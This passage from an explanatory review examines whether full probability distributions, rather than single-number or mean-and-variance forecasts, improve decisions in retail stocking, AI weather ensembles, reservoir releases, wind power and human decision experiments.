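| Whole distribution | Mean | 19.02% | 20.16% | 88.0% |
| Single number | 75th percentile | 6.37% | 5.98% | 85.0% |

The fairest measure of what the distribution adds is the difference between 22.11% and 6.37%, or about 15% more sales value, because those two versions minimise the same percentile. The single-number version still simulated uncertain returns and delivery times, but it treated demand as certain, which left little reason to hold safety stock against high demand. The researchers did not test a normal curve with the same mean and spread, so their result shows the value of allowing for uncertain demand but not how much of that value came from the distribution's shape.

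These gains are in sales value, not profit. The second measure subtracts storage, shipping and return costs but not the price merchants paid for their stock, so a plan that orders too much can look better than it is. Total profit contribution across merchants rose by about 22%, but the average gain per merchant was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to large differences between merchants, some of whom sell very little or are unprofitable.

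Both sides of the comparison also rest on assumptions. Customers cannot buy a size that has sold out, so the researchers had to estimate demand from the usual split between sizes. Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Announcement*, add that the gains are calculated on the assumption that merchants follow every recommendation. A merchant with limited cash may have had a good reason to order less than recommended.

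In the same paper, a newsvendor rule that plans for one period at a time gained 5.07%, about the same as the full system with a single-number forecast. As in the grocery simulation, planning over several weeks mattered about as much as the kind of forecast.

### Why the value of shape is hard to find

A researcher could isolate the value of the true shape by giving a normal forecast and a more flexible one the same mean and standard deviation every day, then comparing the cost of the resulting orders. Few retail studies do anything like this. Ulrich and colleagues come closest, because they included a normal model whose mean and spread both changed daily, and their gamma and negative binomial models differed from it mainly in shape. No family was best for every product, which suggests that the right shape can help but that a retailer cannot rely on one family.

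Comparing results across studies doesn't solve the problem. *A meta analysis of data-driven newsvendor approaches* examined methods that use machine learning to choose order quantities, and found that other researchers could seldom reproduce the results because most studies used small private data sets and different benchmarks, and did not share their code.

### Products that rarely sell

The shape of the distribution matters most clearly for a product that sells nothing in most weeks. Suppose a spare part sells five units in one week out of ten and none in the others. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5. At a critical fractile of 0.95, a normal curve gives an order of 3, which is never the right amount. If a missed sale costs $95 and a leftover costs $5, ordering 3 costs $32.50 a week on average and ordering 5 costs $22.50. At a fractile of 0.85, the normal curve gives an order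 of 2, but the best order is 0.

A shop can easily see from its records that a normal curve is wrong for this part. Estimating the right distribution is harder because two years of weekly data would include only about ten sales. Forecasters therefore often estimate the size of a sale separately from the time between sales, or build a distribution by sampling repeatedly from past records.

Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, tested nine methods of forecasting demand for products that sell intermittently, and several ways of combining them. Seven of the methods learned from each product's own history. The other two, both machine-learning methods, learned from all the products together to get around the shortage of data on each one. The combined forecasts did better than the individual ones, but there was a trade-off between forecast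 accuracy and stock performance.

A score such as the CRPS counts errors across the whole distribution, whereas the cost of stock depends mostly on one high quantile. Wang and colleagues describe a related dispute. John Boylan and Aris Syntetos argued in 2006 that scoring the whole distribution can mislead and that the upper quantiles matter more for stock. Stephan Kolassa replied in 2016 that a single quantile may not be enough.

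### Accuracy and stock costs

The best-known public test of retail forecasts is the M5 competition, held in 2020 with sales data from the US retailer Walmart, both for individual products and for totals across many products. It had one contest for single-number forecasts and another, the uncertainty contest, for forecasts of quantiles. Wang and colleagues report that machine-learning methods did well in both. One of the most successful was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It did especially well on the totals, but stores need forecasts for individual products to decide what to order.

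A more accurate forecast does not always lower inventory costs. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, note that the link between the two may often be weak and depends on the products, the ordering rule and the costs. But Presbitero and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between forecast error and the gain in profit contribution, so gains tended to be larger where forecasts were more accurate. This doesn't prove that accuracy caused the gains, since products that are easy to forecast may also be easier to stock well.

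Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the link directly with M5 data on one California food department. They ran seven forecasting methods through a simulated newsvendor problem over 28 days, with shortages costing 5 per unit and leftovers costing 1. They always set the order equal to the single-number forecast.

| Method | Average absolute error | Average daily cost | Demand met |
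|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 1.505 | 4.521 | 53.4% |
| Holt–Winters (a standard statistical method) | 1.487 | 4.182 | 58.3% |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | 1.293 | 3.854 | 60.5% |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 1.243 | 3.704 | 62.0% |
| Temporal CNN (another neural network) | 1.293 | 3.674 | 63.2% |

Ordering with the temporal CNN cost 18.7% less than repeating yesterday's sales and 12% less than using the statistical method. These savings came from a better single-number forecast, since no order in the test used the spread or shape of the demand distribution.

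The cheapest method wasn't the most accurate. Gradient boosting and the temporal CNN had the same average absolute error, but gradient boosting cost 4.9% more. The absolute error is the average shortage plus the average leftover, while the cost multiplies the shortage by five before adding the leftover. These figures imply that the temporal CNN averaged 0.60 units short and 0.70 left over per day, compared with 0.64 and 0.65 for gradient boosting. On average, the temporal CNN ordered about 0.1 units a day too many, for products that sold about 1.6 a day. That bias helped because shortages cost more than leftovers. When shortages cost 2 per unit instead of 5, the LSTM was cheapest.

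With these costs the critical fractile is 0.83, so a retailer should usually order well above the mean. Orders based on even the best method met only 63% of demand. The retailer could probably have saved more by adding a rough allowance for uncertainty than by switching between good forecasting methods.

Marik and colleagues also simulated a two-tier supply chain, in which a distribution centre supplies several stores and rations its stock in proportion to their requests. They say that forecast errors at the centre affect all the stores it supplies and do disproportionate damage. But they tabulate costs only for the single-tier test, so the size of that damage is unclear.

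Huber (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the value of better forecasts in a doctoral thesis that included tests on bakery data. Methods that learned directly from the data did much better than traditional ones if the data set was large enough. Most of the benefit came from better forecasts rather than a better way of turning them into orders.

### Forecasts that keep changing

Retailers often order in stages and revise their plans as new forecasts arrive, so a forecast that changes a lot can be expensive even if it is accurate. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a newsvendor who can order three periods ahead and then adjust the order twice. Extra units cost more the later the newsvendor buys them, and the penalty for cancelling an order also rises over time.

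In one simulation, two forecasters issued predictive distributions that were equal mixtures of the true distribution and a biased one. The biased distribution's mean was first 8 units above or below the true mean, then 4, and finally 2. The stable forecaster's bias stayed on the same side throughout, while the unstable forecaster's bias switched sides with every update. The usual score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), did not separate the two forecasters, since it was practically identical for both at each stage, at about 2.9, 1.4 and 0.8.

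Over 10,000 periods, the newsvendor earned more with the stable forecasts. Profit was 0.8% to 1.2% higher, depending on the ordering strategy, when units sold for 10, and 2.1% to 3.5% higher when they sold for 5. These gains are as large as many of the gains from knowing the shape of demand.

The newsvendor could also avoid the problem by ignoring the early forecasts and ordering once at the end. Profit was then the same with either forecaster, but because late orders cost more, it was lower than with stable forecasts and staged orders, by 8% when units sold for 10 and by 20% when they sold for 5. The errors in this example follow a simple pattern that a careful newsvendor might learn to correct. Errors in real forecasts are less predictable, so the example shows that unstable forecasts can reduce profit, but not how much they usually reduce it.

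Instability may also lead people to distrust a forecast or change it by hand. Van Belle and colleagues quote the economist William Nordhaus, who reported in 1987 that one forecaster smoothed his forecasts because more accurate but jumpy ones would "drive his customers crazy".

Their own remedy is to penalize large changes between successive forecasts, as well as large errors, when training a model. On two data sets this made the forecasts steadier without much loss of accuracy. The forecaster can apply the penalty mainly to the upper tail, where changes are most likely to alter a retailer's orders, and let the rest of the distribution respond to new sales.

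## Evidence from weather, water and electricity

Weather services are much better placed than shops to forecast the shape of a distribution, because they issue forecasts several times a day for thousands of places and can soon compare each one with what happened. They usually use an ensemble, a set of simulated futures whose distribution doesn't have to follow any standard curve.

### Building an ensemble

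A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how the atmosphere will change. Because nobody can measure the current state exactly, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points and use the share of runs with rain as the chance of rain. They may also vary the model itself, according to the National Research Council.

*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) chooses the ensemble's starting points. ECMWF takes the analysis, adds the difference between one of several alternative analyses and their average, and then adds a random mixture of further disturbances. It adjusts the size of these disturbances to calibrate the ensemble. The spread therefore depends in part on how past forecasts turned out, which partly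 answers Thompson and Smith's complaint that such probabilities describe only "model-land".

### Averages that cannot happen

Suppose a storm is approaching an island. Half of the forecast runs take it 100 km north of the island and half take it 100 km south. The average track goes straight over the island, which the storm misses in every run.

The average wind is even more misleading. In the northern hemisphere, air circles a storm anticlockwise, so the island's wind will be, say, 30 m/s from the west if the storm passes to the north and 30 m/s from the east if it passes to the south. These average to zero, so the average forecast is calm even though a gale is certain.

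Adding the standard deviation only partly fixes this. The east–west wind has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30 m/s, and a normal curve with those values gives a 26% chance of a wind slower than 10 m/s, when the true chance is zero.

Developers of AI weather models ran into the same problem during training. The early models learned from decades of past weather by minimising squared error, and the best forecast under squared error is the mean. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows the result for Typhoon Hagibis, which caused over $17 billion of damage when it struck Japan in 2019. GraphCast, an AI model trained on squared error, forecast a blurred typhoon one day ahead and a blurrier one 15 days ahead. Its forecasts resembled the average of an ensemble, while the ensemble's individual runs stayed sharp. GraphCast also badly underestimated wind speeds, for the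 same reason that the average wind on the island is zero.

Such a model still produces blurred forecasts when it is run from varied starting points. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, and the resulting ensemble scored better than ECMWF's on only 27% of the quantities they tested and was consistently overconfident. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that smoothing makes the runs too similar, so their spread understates the uncertainty.

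### AI ensembles

Google DeepMind's GenCast generates sharp individual forecasts instead of averages. It refines random noise step by step into a state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead that fits the two states before it. Repeating this 30 times gives a 15-day forecast, and different starting noise gives a different forecast. Price and colleagues found that, on 2019 weather, GenCast had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

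Newer systems use the CRPS itself for training. For two simulated values x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, one version of the score is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Lower scores are better, and the last term lowers the score when the model produces futures that differ from one another. On the island, a model that always forecasts no wind scores 30, while a model that draws each value at random from the two possible winds scores 15 on average. The first model would have the lower squared error.

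*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to GenCast trained in this way. The new model needs only one pass through the network for each time step, so it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast. It was also more accurate on a wide range of measures.

ECMWF put an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation in July 2025 alongside its physics-based one. Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25% in upper-air forecasts, and better forecasts of temperature near the ground. The AI ensemble was worse for wind speed 10 metres above the ground. Its spread was also too wide for many upper-air variables, probably because it uses starting disturbances from the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors.

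Extreme weather remains difficult for both ensembles. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the highest totals, the AI ensemble by more. Lang and Magnusson think one likely reason is its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km.

ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* describes the current version, which replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 alternative forecasts four times a day. The model still starts from the physics-based analysis, so changes to that analysis can make its forecasts worse. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that an update to the analysis raised the old version's errors in near-ground temperature by up to 20%. Training the new version on some of the updated data removed nearly all of that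 increase.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also runs both AI and physics-based ensembles. Its *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the AI ensemble extends useful forecasts by a day, and that the two combined do better than either alone. Google's newest system forecasts hour by hour and takes in recent satellite images directly. The abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, published in September 2026, reports significantly better rain forecasts than those of earlier global models. In *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), Google DeepMind says its cyclone model can give an extra day of warning.

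### A bell curve fitted to an ensemble

The 50 forecasts in a weather ensemble form a distribution with its own shape, but using that shape doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. For wind speed, the raw physics-based forecasts were substantially better than the AI ones. Correcting both using past errors improved them and narrowed the gap.

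One of the two correction methods tested uses only the mean and variance of the 50 values. It adjusts both and then assumes a normal curve cut off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative. The other, quantile regression, does not assume a shape for the distribution. It takes the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of the ensemble and estimates how each quantile of the real wind speed depends on them.

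The method based on the mean and variance did better on most measures, especially at short lead times. This is some of the most direct evidence in favour of mean and variance, because both methods used the same ensembles and were tested against the same outcomes. Kocsis and Baran point out that methods with no assumed shape are often better in other studies. The cut-off normal curve also takes into account that wind speed cannot fall below zero, and no single bell curve would be adequate for the island in the storm's path.

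### Which users gain from probabilities

Meteorologists convert forecast quality into money with a measure called relative economic value. It builds on the cost–loss rule, under which a user protects when the probability of a bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Let E stand for a user's average expense:

relative economic value = (E without a forecast − E with the forecast) / (E without a forecast − E with a perfect forecast)

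Someone without a forecast knows only how often the event happens, so they either always protect or never do, whichever is cheaper. A forecast's relative economic value is 0 if it is no better than this strategy and 1 if it is as good as perfect knowledge. Plotting this value against the cost–loss ratio shows it for every kind of user.

Suppose an event happens on 100 days out of 1,000. A yes-or-no forecast gives a warning on 80 days, and the event follows on 45 of them. It also happens on 55 of the 920 days without a warning. Each user loses $100 if the event happens when they are unprotected, but they pay different amounts for protection.

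| Cost of protection | Expense when following the forecast | Expense without a forecast | Expense with a perfect forecast | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $5,660 | $2,000 (always protect) | $200 | below 0 |
| $10 | $6,300 | $10,000 (either) | $1,000 | 0.41 |
| $70 | $11,100 | $10,000 (never protect) | $7,000 | below 0 |

The event follows 6% of the all-clears and 56% of the warnings. A user with a ratio below 0.06 should protect even after an all-clear, and one with a ratio above 0.56 shouldn't protect even after a warning. The forecast has no value to either user because it can't change what they do.

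Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) report a curve with almost exactly those limits in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*. They turned Aardvark, an AI system that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations, into an ensemble of 49 by adding random variation in two places. The events were unusually high or low values of six variables, such as temperature, pressure and wind. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for cost–loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble from about 0.01 to 0.89. The users who gained most clearly therefore had very cheap or rather expensive protection, like the first and last in the table.

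Ten days ahead, the single forecast's curve peaked at only 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the ensemble's. One likely reason is that a blurred forecast seldom reaches extreme values, so it rarely leads to a warning.

The comparison overstates the value of probabilities alone. The ensemble's average was also a better single forecast than the original, by 11% across all variables and lead times, so some of the gain would remain if users saw only that average. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of the distribution's shape, because Almeida and colleagues compared the ensemble only with a single number, and a mean and standard deviation would also have given each user a probability.

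Price and colleagues used the same measure to compare the GenCast and ECMWF ensembles. For heat above 99.99% of past values, and a cost–loss ratio of 0.05, GenCast's next-day forecasts had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's advantage was 11% one day ahead and 106% five days ahead.

Users with even cheaper protection may gain nothing from any current system. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that AI models struggle to provide value for rain, wind speed and a measure of upper-air pressure when protection costs less than 1% of the loss it prevents. Ensemble size is part of the problem. If an event has a 2% chance, a perfect 50-run ensemble will miss it entirely 36% of the time. The levee town, which should act at a probability of 2%, would then get a forecast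 of zero.

### Monsoon forecasts in use

In 2025, 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states received weekly monsoon forecasts. Aitken and colleagues describe how the system behind the forecasts combines two AI weather models with updated historical odds.

The AI models could not reliably forecast the start of the lasting rains on their own. The rains count as lasting only if no long dry spell follows, so forecasting their start 15 days ahead requires a 45-day rain forecast, and AI models aren't reliable that far ahead. One model's forecasts were also overconfident and did worse than the updated historical odds until the researchers corrected them. The combined system gives more weight to a forecast wet spell at times of year when such spells usually last.

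Aitken and colleagues tested the system on each year from 2000 to 2024, training it on the other years. For forecasts one week ahead, its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) was about 15% better than that of the updated odds. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted to four weeks. In 2025 the monsoon's advance paused unusually, and the system predicted the dry period. Its Brier score that year was about 20% better than that of fixed historical odds, which were easy to beat in such an unusual season.

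A good score doesn't establish that farmers benefited. Aitken and colleagues cite earlier randomised experiments on the effect on farmers, in which people who received forecasts changed their planting and spending. They argue that changed decisions are a better test than one season's harvest, because a forecast can help a farmer manage risk and still lower their income, as in the insurance example. This is a sensible way to judge a forecast of risk, but only if farmers understand the probabilities correctly, because a farmer who misreads a 30% chance may also change their plans.

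### Releasing water before a flood

A reservoir operator who expects a flood must decide how much water to release beforehand. Releasing too little risks a flood downstream, and releasing too much wastes water that farms and power stations could use. Operators often put a single inflow forecast directly into their calculations. Todini (2014) uses a simplified case to argue against this practice in *The role of predictive uncertainty in the operational management of reservoirs*.

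Let each unit of released water cost c₁ and each unit above the reservoir's capacity K cause damage c₂. The future volume has mean μ and standard deviation σ. An operator who trusts the single forecast releases μ − K, which would leave the reservoir exactly full. If the future volume is normally distributed, the best release is

μ − K + σz

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution reaches the probability 1 − c₁/c₂. This is the newsvendor's rule again, with the operator making room for a high quantile of the volume.

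Suppose the reservoir holds 600 million cubic metres, and the forecast volume has a mean of 750 million and a standard deviation of 80 million. Each million cubic metres released costs $10,000, and each million above capacity does $200,000 of damage. Releasing 150 million leaves a 50% chance of a flood and costs $7.9 million on average, including the damage. Releasing about 282 million gives the lowest average cost, $3.2 million.

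Under Todini's formula, the single-forecast release is also best when flood damage costs twice as much per unit as released water. He writes that this happens when the two unit costs are equal, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because flood damage usually costs far more than twice as much.

The saving in this case comes entirely from accounting for the spread, because a normal density is fully described by its mean and variance, although he presents the case as a reason to use the full predictive density. To see what the shape adds, suppose the reservoir already holds 500 million cubic metres, and the inflow has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 80, as before, but follows a lognormal curve with a long upper tail. The best release rises from 282 million to 298 million, and an operator who assumes a normal curve pays less than 1% more than necessary. If the damage is 100 times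 the cost of released water instead of 20 times, the normal assumption costs about 9% more than necessary, and ignoring the uncertainty altogether costs about seven times the minimum.

Todini also reports results from Lake Como in northern Italy, where managers have used a system based on predictive distributions since 1997. Researchers simulated how the system's rules would have performed from 1981 to 1995. Compared with the managers' actual decisions in those years, the simulated rules reduced flooding in the city of Como by over 30% and the water shortage by 12%, and raised electricity production by 3%. But those managers had neither the system's forecasts nor its optimised rules, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using the distribution.

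The often-quoted figure for Lake Nasser, the reservoir behind the Aswan High Dam, has the same problem. Reggiani, Talbi and Todini (2022), in *Towards Informed Water Resources Planning and Management*, report that planning with a predictive distribution cut losses by over 65%. The comparison rule was based on the average historical inflow for each month and used no forecast. A planner who used a single forecast from the same simple model might have achieved much of that gain.

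Reggiani and colleagues note that yearly average flows are often close to normal, but monthly and seasonal river flows and rainfall are clearly skewed. They add that when the distribution isn't normal, a forecast given as an average plus or minus one standard deviation isn't enough to calculate expected losses. The lognormal example is consistent with this, but the error from using only the mean and standard deviation is small unless floods are very costly.

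### Promising wind power

Wind farms sell electricity before they know how much they will produce. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with an AI one on this problem, and on protecting crops from frost and people from heat. In the wind problem, a producer promises one of ten levels of output or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The paper finds that the forecast with better standard scores doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. The ranking of the two ensembles changed even between similar tasks.

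That comparison is between two full ensembles, so it takes a separate, small calculation to show how much a producer would lose with a simpler forecast. Suppose a 100-megawatt wind farm earns $50 for each megawatt-hour it promises for a certain hour, pays $150 for each one it fails to deliver, and earns nothing for any surplus. By the newsvendor rule, the best promise is the one-third quantile (50/150) of output.

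A power producer might face either of two forecasts for a given hour. In the first, any output from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In the second, a weather front will arrive either before or after the hour, so output will be either 21 or 79, with equal chances. Both forecasts have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 29, so a producer who uses only those two numbers will promise the same output in both cases.

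| Forecast the producer uses | Promise (MWh) | Average profit, any output equally likely | Average profit, weather front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 50 | $625 | $325 |
| Mean and standard deviation, with a normal curve | 37.5 | $820 | $638 |
| Whole distribution | 33.3 or 21 | $833 | $1,050 |

When output is spread smoothly, knowing the standard deviation as well as the mean is worth $195, and knowing the shape is worth only $13 more. With the front, knowing the shape adds $412, or 65%. The value of a whole distribution therefore depends heavily on how often wind farms face two distinct outcomes, a pattern that shows up in an ensemble but not in a standard deviation.

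The penalty matters as well. In *A Set of New Tools to Measure the Effective Value*, Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2025) study decisions of this type, with linear costs, and find that the value of a probabilistic forecast depends strongly on a feature of the problem they call the risk ratio. In the example, lowering the penalty from $150 to $100 makes the median the best promise. A producer with smoothly spread output then needs only the mean, because the mean and median are both 50.

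Grid operators keep reserves, spare power for when supply falls short. To decide how much to keep, they need to know the total output of many wind farms. If ten farms each have a 10% chance of no wind, the chance that all ten have no wind is 10% if one weather system controls them all, and one in ten billion if they are independent. The forecast for each separate farm is the same in both cases.

Price and colleagues tested GenCast on totals of this kind, using wind forecasts for 5,344 wind farms. They converted wind speed to power with a standard curve and added up the output of farms in the same region. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble up to two days ahead, and 10–20% better from two to four days ahead. But the researchers calculated actual output from estimates of past winds, not meter readings, and CRPS measures forecast error in megawatts, so the test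 doesn't show how much the better forecasts would save in reserves.

### Why storage needs whole paths

A battery's operator needs to know the order in which surpluses and shortages will come, as well as how large they may be, because the energy stored at the end of one hour affects what the battery can do in the next. Suppose a small island's wind turbines produce either 1 megawatt-hour too much or 1 too little in each of four hours. In one forecast, surpluses and shortages alternate, and either may come first. In another, two surpluses are followed by two shortages, or the other way round. In both forecasts, every hour has a 50% chance of a shortage and the total over four hours is always zero.

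To avoid both blackouts and waste, the island needs a 2 megawatt-hour battery, half full at the start, under the first forecast and a 4 megawatt-hour battery under the second. The two forecasts have the same distribution for each hour and the same distribution for the total, so those distributions alone don't determine what size of battery the island needs.

The covariances between hours would distinguish them, as they did for the shop's two days. But covariances aren't always enough. Suppose the island again has a surplus or shortage of 1 megawatt-hour in each hour, now for three hours, and write + for a surplus and − for a shortage. One forecast gives equal chances to + + +, + − −, − + − and − − +. The other gives equal chances to the reverse of each, − − −, − + +, + − + and + + −. Both have the same mean and variance in every hour and no correlation between any two hours. To be sure of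 avoiding a blackout, the island must start with 2 megawatt-hours in the battery under the first forecast and 3 under the second.

Ensembles fit this problem well because each run is a complete path through time, so an operator can test a charging plan on every one. The paths are useful only if each hour follows realistically from the one before. Alet and colleagues found that their model captured realistic patterns across space even though they trained it only on the score at each separate place. They think this works because each run depends on 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe, which makes distant places vary together.

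Correcting a forecast can destroy these patterns. Kocsis and Baran's bell curves give a separate distribution for each station and lead time, but don't show how those distributions are related. A wind farm promising power for a single hour can use such a curve directly, but a battery operator must first rebuild the paths over time, for example by putting the corrected values in the same rank order as the original runs.

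## Whether people decide better with distributions

A computer can test a battery's charging plan on every path in an ensemble, but many forecasts go to a person who has to decide without that help. The forecaster may leave out something the best decision depends on, as happened when the levee town was given only a mean and standard deviation, and readers can't recover it. Or the forecast may contain everything the decision needs, but the reader may not use it. Extra detail fixes the first problem but can make the forecast harder to use. The theorem that calibrated probabilities help every user doesn't settle whether extra detail helps people, because it assumes that users pick the best action under those probabilities.

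### Salting the roads

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised a game to test whether weather forecasts should include their uncertainty (*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*). Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used a version of it in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, and LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes that version in detail. Each player keeps a town's roads free of ice for 120 virtual winter nights. Salting costs $1,000, and not salting brings a $6,000 penalty if the temperature falls to freezing. The player should therefore salt whenever the chance of frost is at least one in six, or about 17%.

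The 304 students in the first experiment each saw one of four kinds of forecast. One group saw only the expected overnight low. Two groups saw the expected low and the chance of frost, given either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The fourth group saw the expected low and a software recommendation to salt or not, which followed the 17% rule exactly. The forecasts missed the true temperature by about 3°F on average on half the nights, and by about 6°F on the other half.

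LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost, which removes the effect of luck. The table shows how far the costs of the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts exceeded the lowest possible cost. The last row shows the cost of salting every night without reading a forecast.

| Forecast | Extra cost per night, more accurate forecasts | Extra cost per night, less accurate forecasts |
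|---|---|---|
| Expected low only | $140 | $521 |
| Expected low and software's advice | $127 | $459 |
| Expected low and percentage chance of frost | $91 | $355 |
| Expected low and days in 100 with frost | $89 | $320 |
| None (salt every night) | $76 | $0 |

Players who saw the chance of frost made better decisions than players who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. But the average player in every group would have done better by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. Among the 134 players who started with the less accurate forecasts, all four groups performed about equally.

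The players seem to have understood the probabilities without knowing how to act on them. On nights with a 10–16% chance of frost, those who saw the percentage salted needlessly 10% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw only the temperature. On nights with a 17–23% chance, when they should have salted, those who saw the percentage left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Some players said they had salted when the chance of frost was above a certain level, which averaged about 30%. Of the 155 players who saw probabilities, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

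### Opening the flood gate

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) describes a flood game played by 98 people at a geoscience conference. Players started with 30,000 tokens and could protect a town by opening a gate, which cost 2,000 tokens each time. If the river rose above 3.9 m while the gate was closed, they paid 7,000. They saw six forecasts, each with an expected river level, an error margin and a probability of flooding. They then played the same six cases in a different order, without the probabilities and with error margins only for the last two.

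Without the full information, 72 players finished with less money than before and 14 with more. The average player finished with 3,000 tokens fewer.

Two of the forecasts help explain the difference. One was for 3.81 m with a margin of 0.07 m, which meant a 10% chance of a flood. The other was for 3.52 m with a margin of 0.51 m, which meant a 24% chance. When the players saw only the expected levels, 83% opened the gate for the 3.81 m forecast and 10% for the 3.52 m forecast. With the probabilities, 6% opened it for the 3.81 m forecast and 45% for the 3.52 m forecast.

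Under the cost–loss rule, players should open the gate when the chance of a flood is above 2,000/7,000, or 29%. Two of the six forecasts met this condition. In the game with full information, the majority opened the gate only for those two, and 36 players made the best choice for all six.

The order of the games weakens this evidence, because everyone played with the full information first. The second game also began with a flood that cost most players 7,000 tokens at once, and Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made players too cautious afterwards. Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013) reports that 80 hydrologists had lower costs with probabilities in a similar game, but they also played the version without uncertainty second.

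The game doesn't test whether knowing the distribution's shape helps people decide. A normal curve with the expected level as its mean and the error margin as its standard deviation gives flood probabilities within one percentage point of those the players saw. The salting game has the same limitation, because LeClerc assumed that each night's possible temperatures followed a normal curve.

### Catching a bus

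In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) showed people whole distributions. Each of the 408 online participants saw one of ten displays and made up to 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. They earned coins, later converted to real money, for time spent on something enjoyable, such as watching television or eating brunch with friends, and lost coins for waiting at the stop.

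The best display was a quantile dotplot with 50 dots stacked along a time axis. Each dot represents a 2% chance, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas. If five dots lie to the left of the eight-minute mark, the bus has a 10% chance of coming before then.

By the last round, people with this display made decisions worth 97% of the highest possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw a single arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus had not yet come worked nearly as well. The familiar density curve worked less well, although it shows the same distribution, so readers missed some of its information.

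Three of the displays gave a single quantile in words, such as a time with an 85% chance that the bus would come then or later. The 60% and 99% versions came close to the best displays, while the 85% version was hardly better than showing a single arrival time. Since 85% lies between the other two, chance may explain part of this pattern. A dotplot with 20 dots had almost exactly the same average payoff as the 99% version, though decisions based on the 99% version varied more. One well-chosen quantile was nearly as useful as the whole distribution in this task, but a designer would have had trouble choosing it in advance.

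### Ordering towards the average

People do much worse with a known distribution in the newsvendor problem. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, told MBA students that demand for a product was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12 francs, and unsold units were worthless. A unit cost 3 francs in the high-profit rounds and 9 in the low-profit rounds, so the critical fractiles were 0.75 and 0.25 and the best orders were 225 and 75, respectively. Students could look up the distribution of profit for any order and the probability that demand would exceed it.

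The students ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one. In a second experiment, students who had spent a two-hour class on this problem the year before made the same mistake. Davis and Flicker repeated the original experiment at two universities (*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, 2023).

| Players | Number | Average high-profit order (best: 225) | Average low-profit order (best: 75) |
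|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment | 33 | 177 | 134 |
| Schweitzer and Cachon, students taught the problem | 20 | 187 | 142 |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell University | 40 | 196 | 131 |
| Davis and Flicker, University of Texas at Dallas | 40 | 178 | 135 |

The average order in the original experiment lost 5% of the best expected profit for the high-profit product and 61% for the low-profit one. Demand in this game has a mean of about 150 and a standard deviation of about 87. A player who knew only those two numbers and assumed a normal curve would order about 208 in the high-profit rounds and 92 in the low-profit rounds, losing 0.5% and 5% of the best expected profit. The students had the whole distribution and lost about ten times as much, so in this game how people used the forecast mattered far more than whether it was cut to a mean and variance.

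The students did use some of the information. A player who always ordered the average demand would lose 11% of the best possible profit in the high-profit rounds and nearly all of it in the low-profit rounds.

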